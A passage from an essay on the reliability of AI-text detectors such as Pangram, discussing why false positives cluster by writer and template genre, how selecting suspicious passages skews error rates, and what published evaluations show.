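Passages by the same writer are not independent either, even when they do not overlap. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of passages by one writer in a hundred and never wrongly flags the others. The average is still 0.02 percent. But a search of 1,000 passages by that one writer would produce about 20 false flags, compared with none for any other writer, and each would look like further evidence that she had used AI.

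Choosing a passage because it looks suspicious causes a different problem. DeBoer's accuser singled out a section as machine-written rather than picking 300 words at random. If readers and detectors react to the same phrases, detectors will wrongly flag suspicious-looking human passages more often than human passages in general. But suspicion can also be well founded, in which case machine text is more common among the chosen passages. The first effect makes a flag less reliable and the second makes it more reliable, and no published error rate shows which is larger. A flag on a passage written before chatbots existed is wrong, however suspicious the passage looks.

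A critic of the detector can select examples as well. DeBoer deliberately wrote a text that Pangram flagged, in about fifteen minutes according to techtrenches.dev. Spero replied that such tests should be kept apart from error rates for ordinary writing. They show that a person can write something the detector flags, but he is right that they do not show how often it fails. Unselected samples are better evidence of frequency. A university teacher sampled about fifty reading responses per semester for *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, and Pangram rated all 278 from before ChatGPT as human. Pangram reports no false positives on 25,996 school essays. Emily considers a perfect result suspect because it can mean that the test essays were in the training data. That is possible, but a detector with the false positive rate of 1 in 24,000 claimed for Pangram 4 would make no mistakes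 on that many essays about a third of the time.

In some formulaic genres, the average false positive rate doesn't apply and errors aren't independent. Pangram's overall rate is too low for the templates, lists and technical manuals that the company warns customers about. Other conventional genres are less affected: Masrour and colleagues report rates of 0.02 percent for recipes and 0.01 percent for one company's software documentation. When a template does cause a false positive, the error repeats. If thirty students fill in the same laboratory form in nearly the same words, the detector may well flag all thirty, and their teacher could treat the flags as separate cases of cheating.
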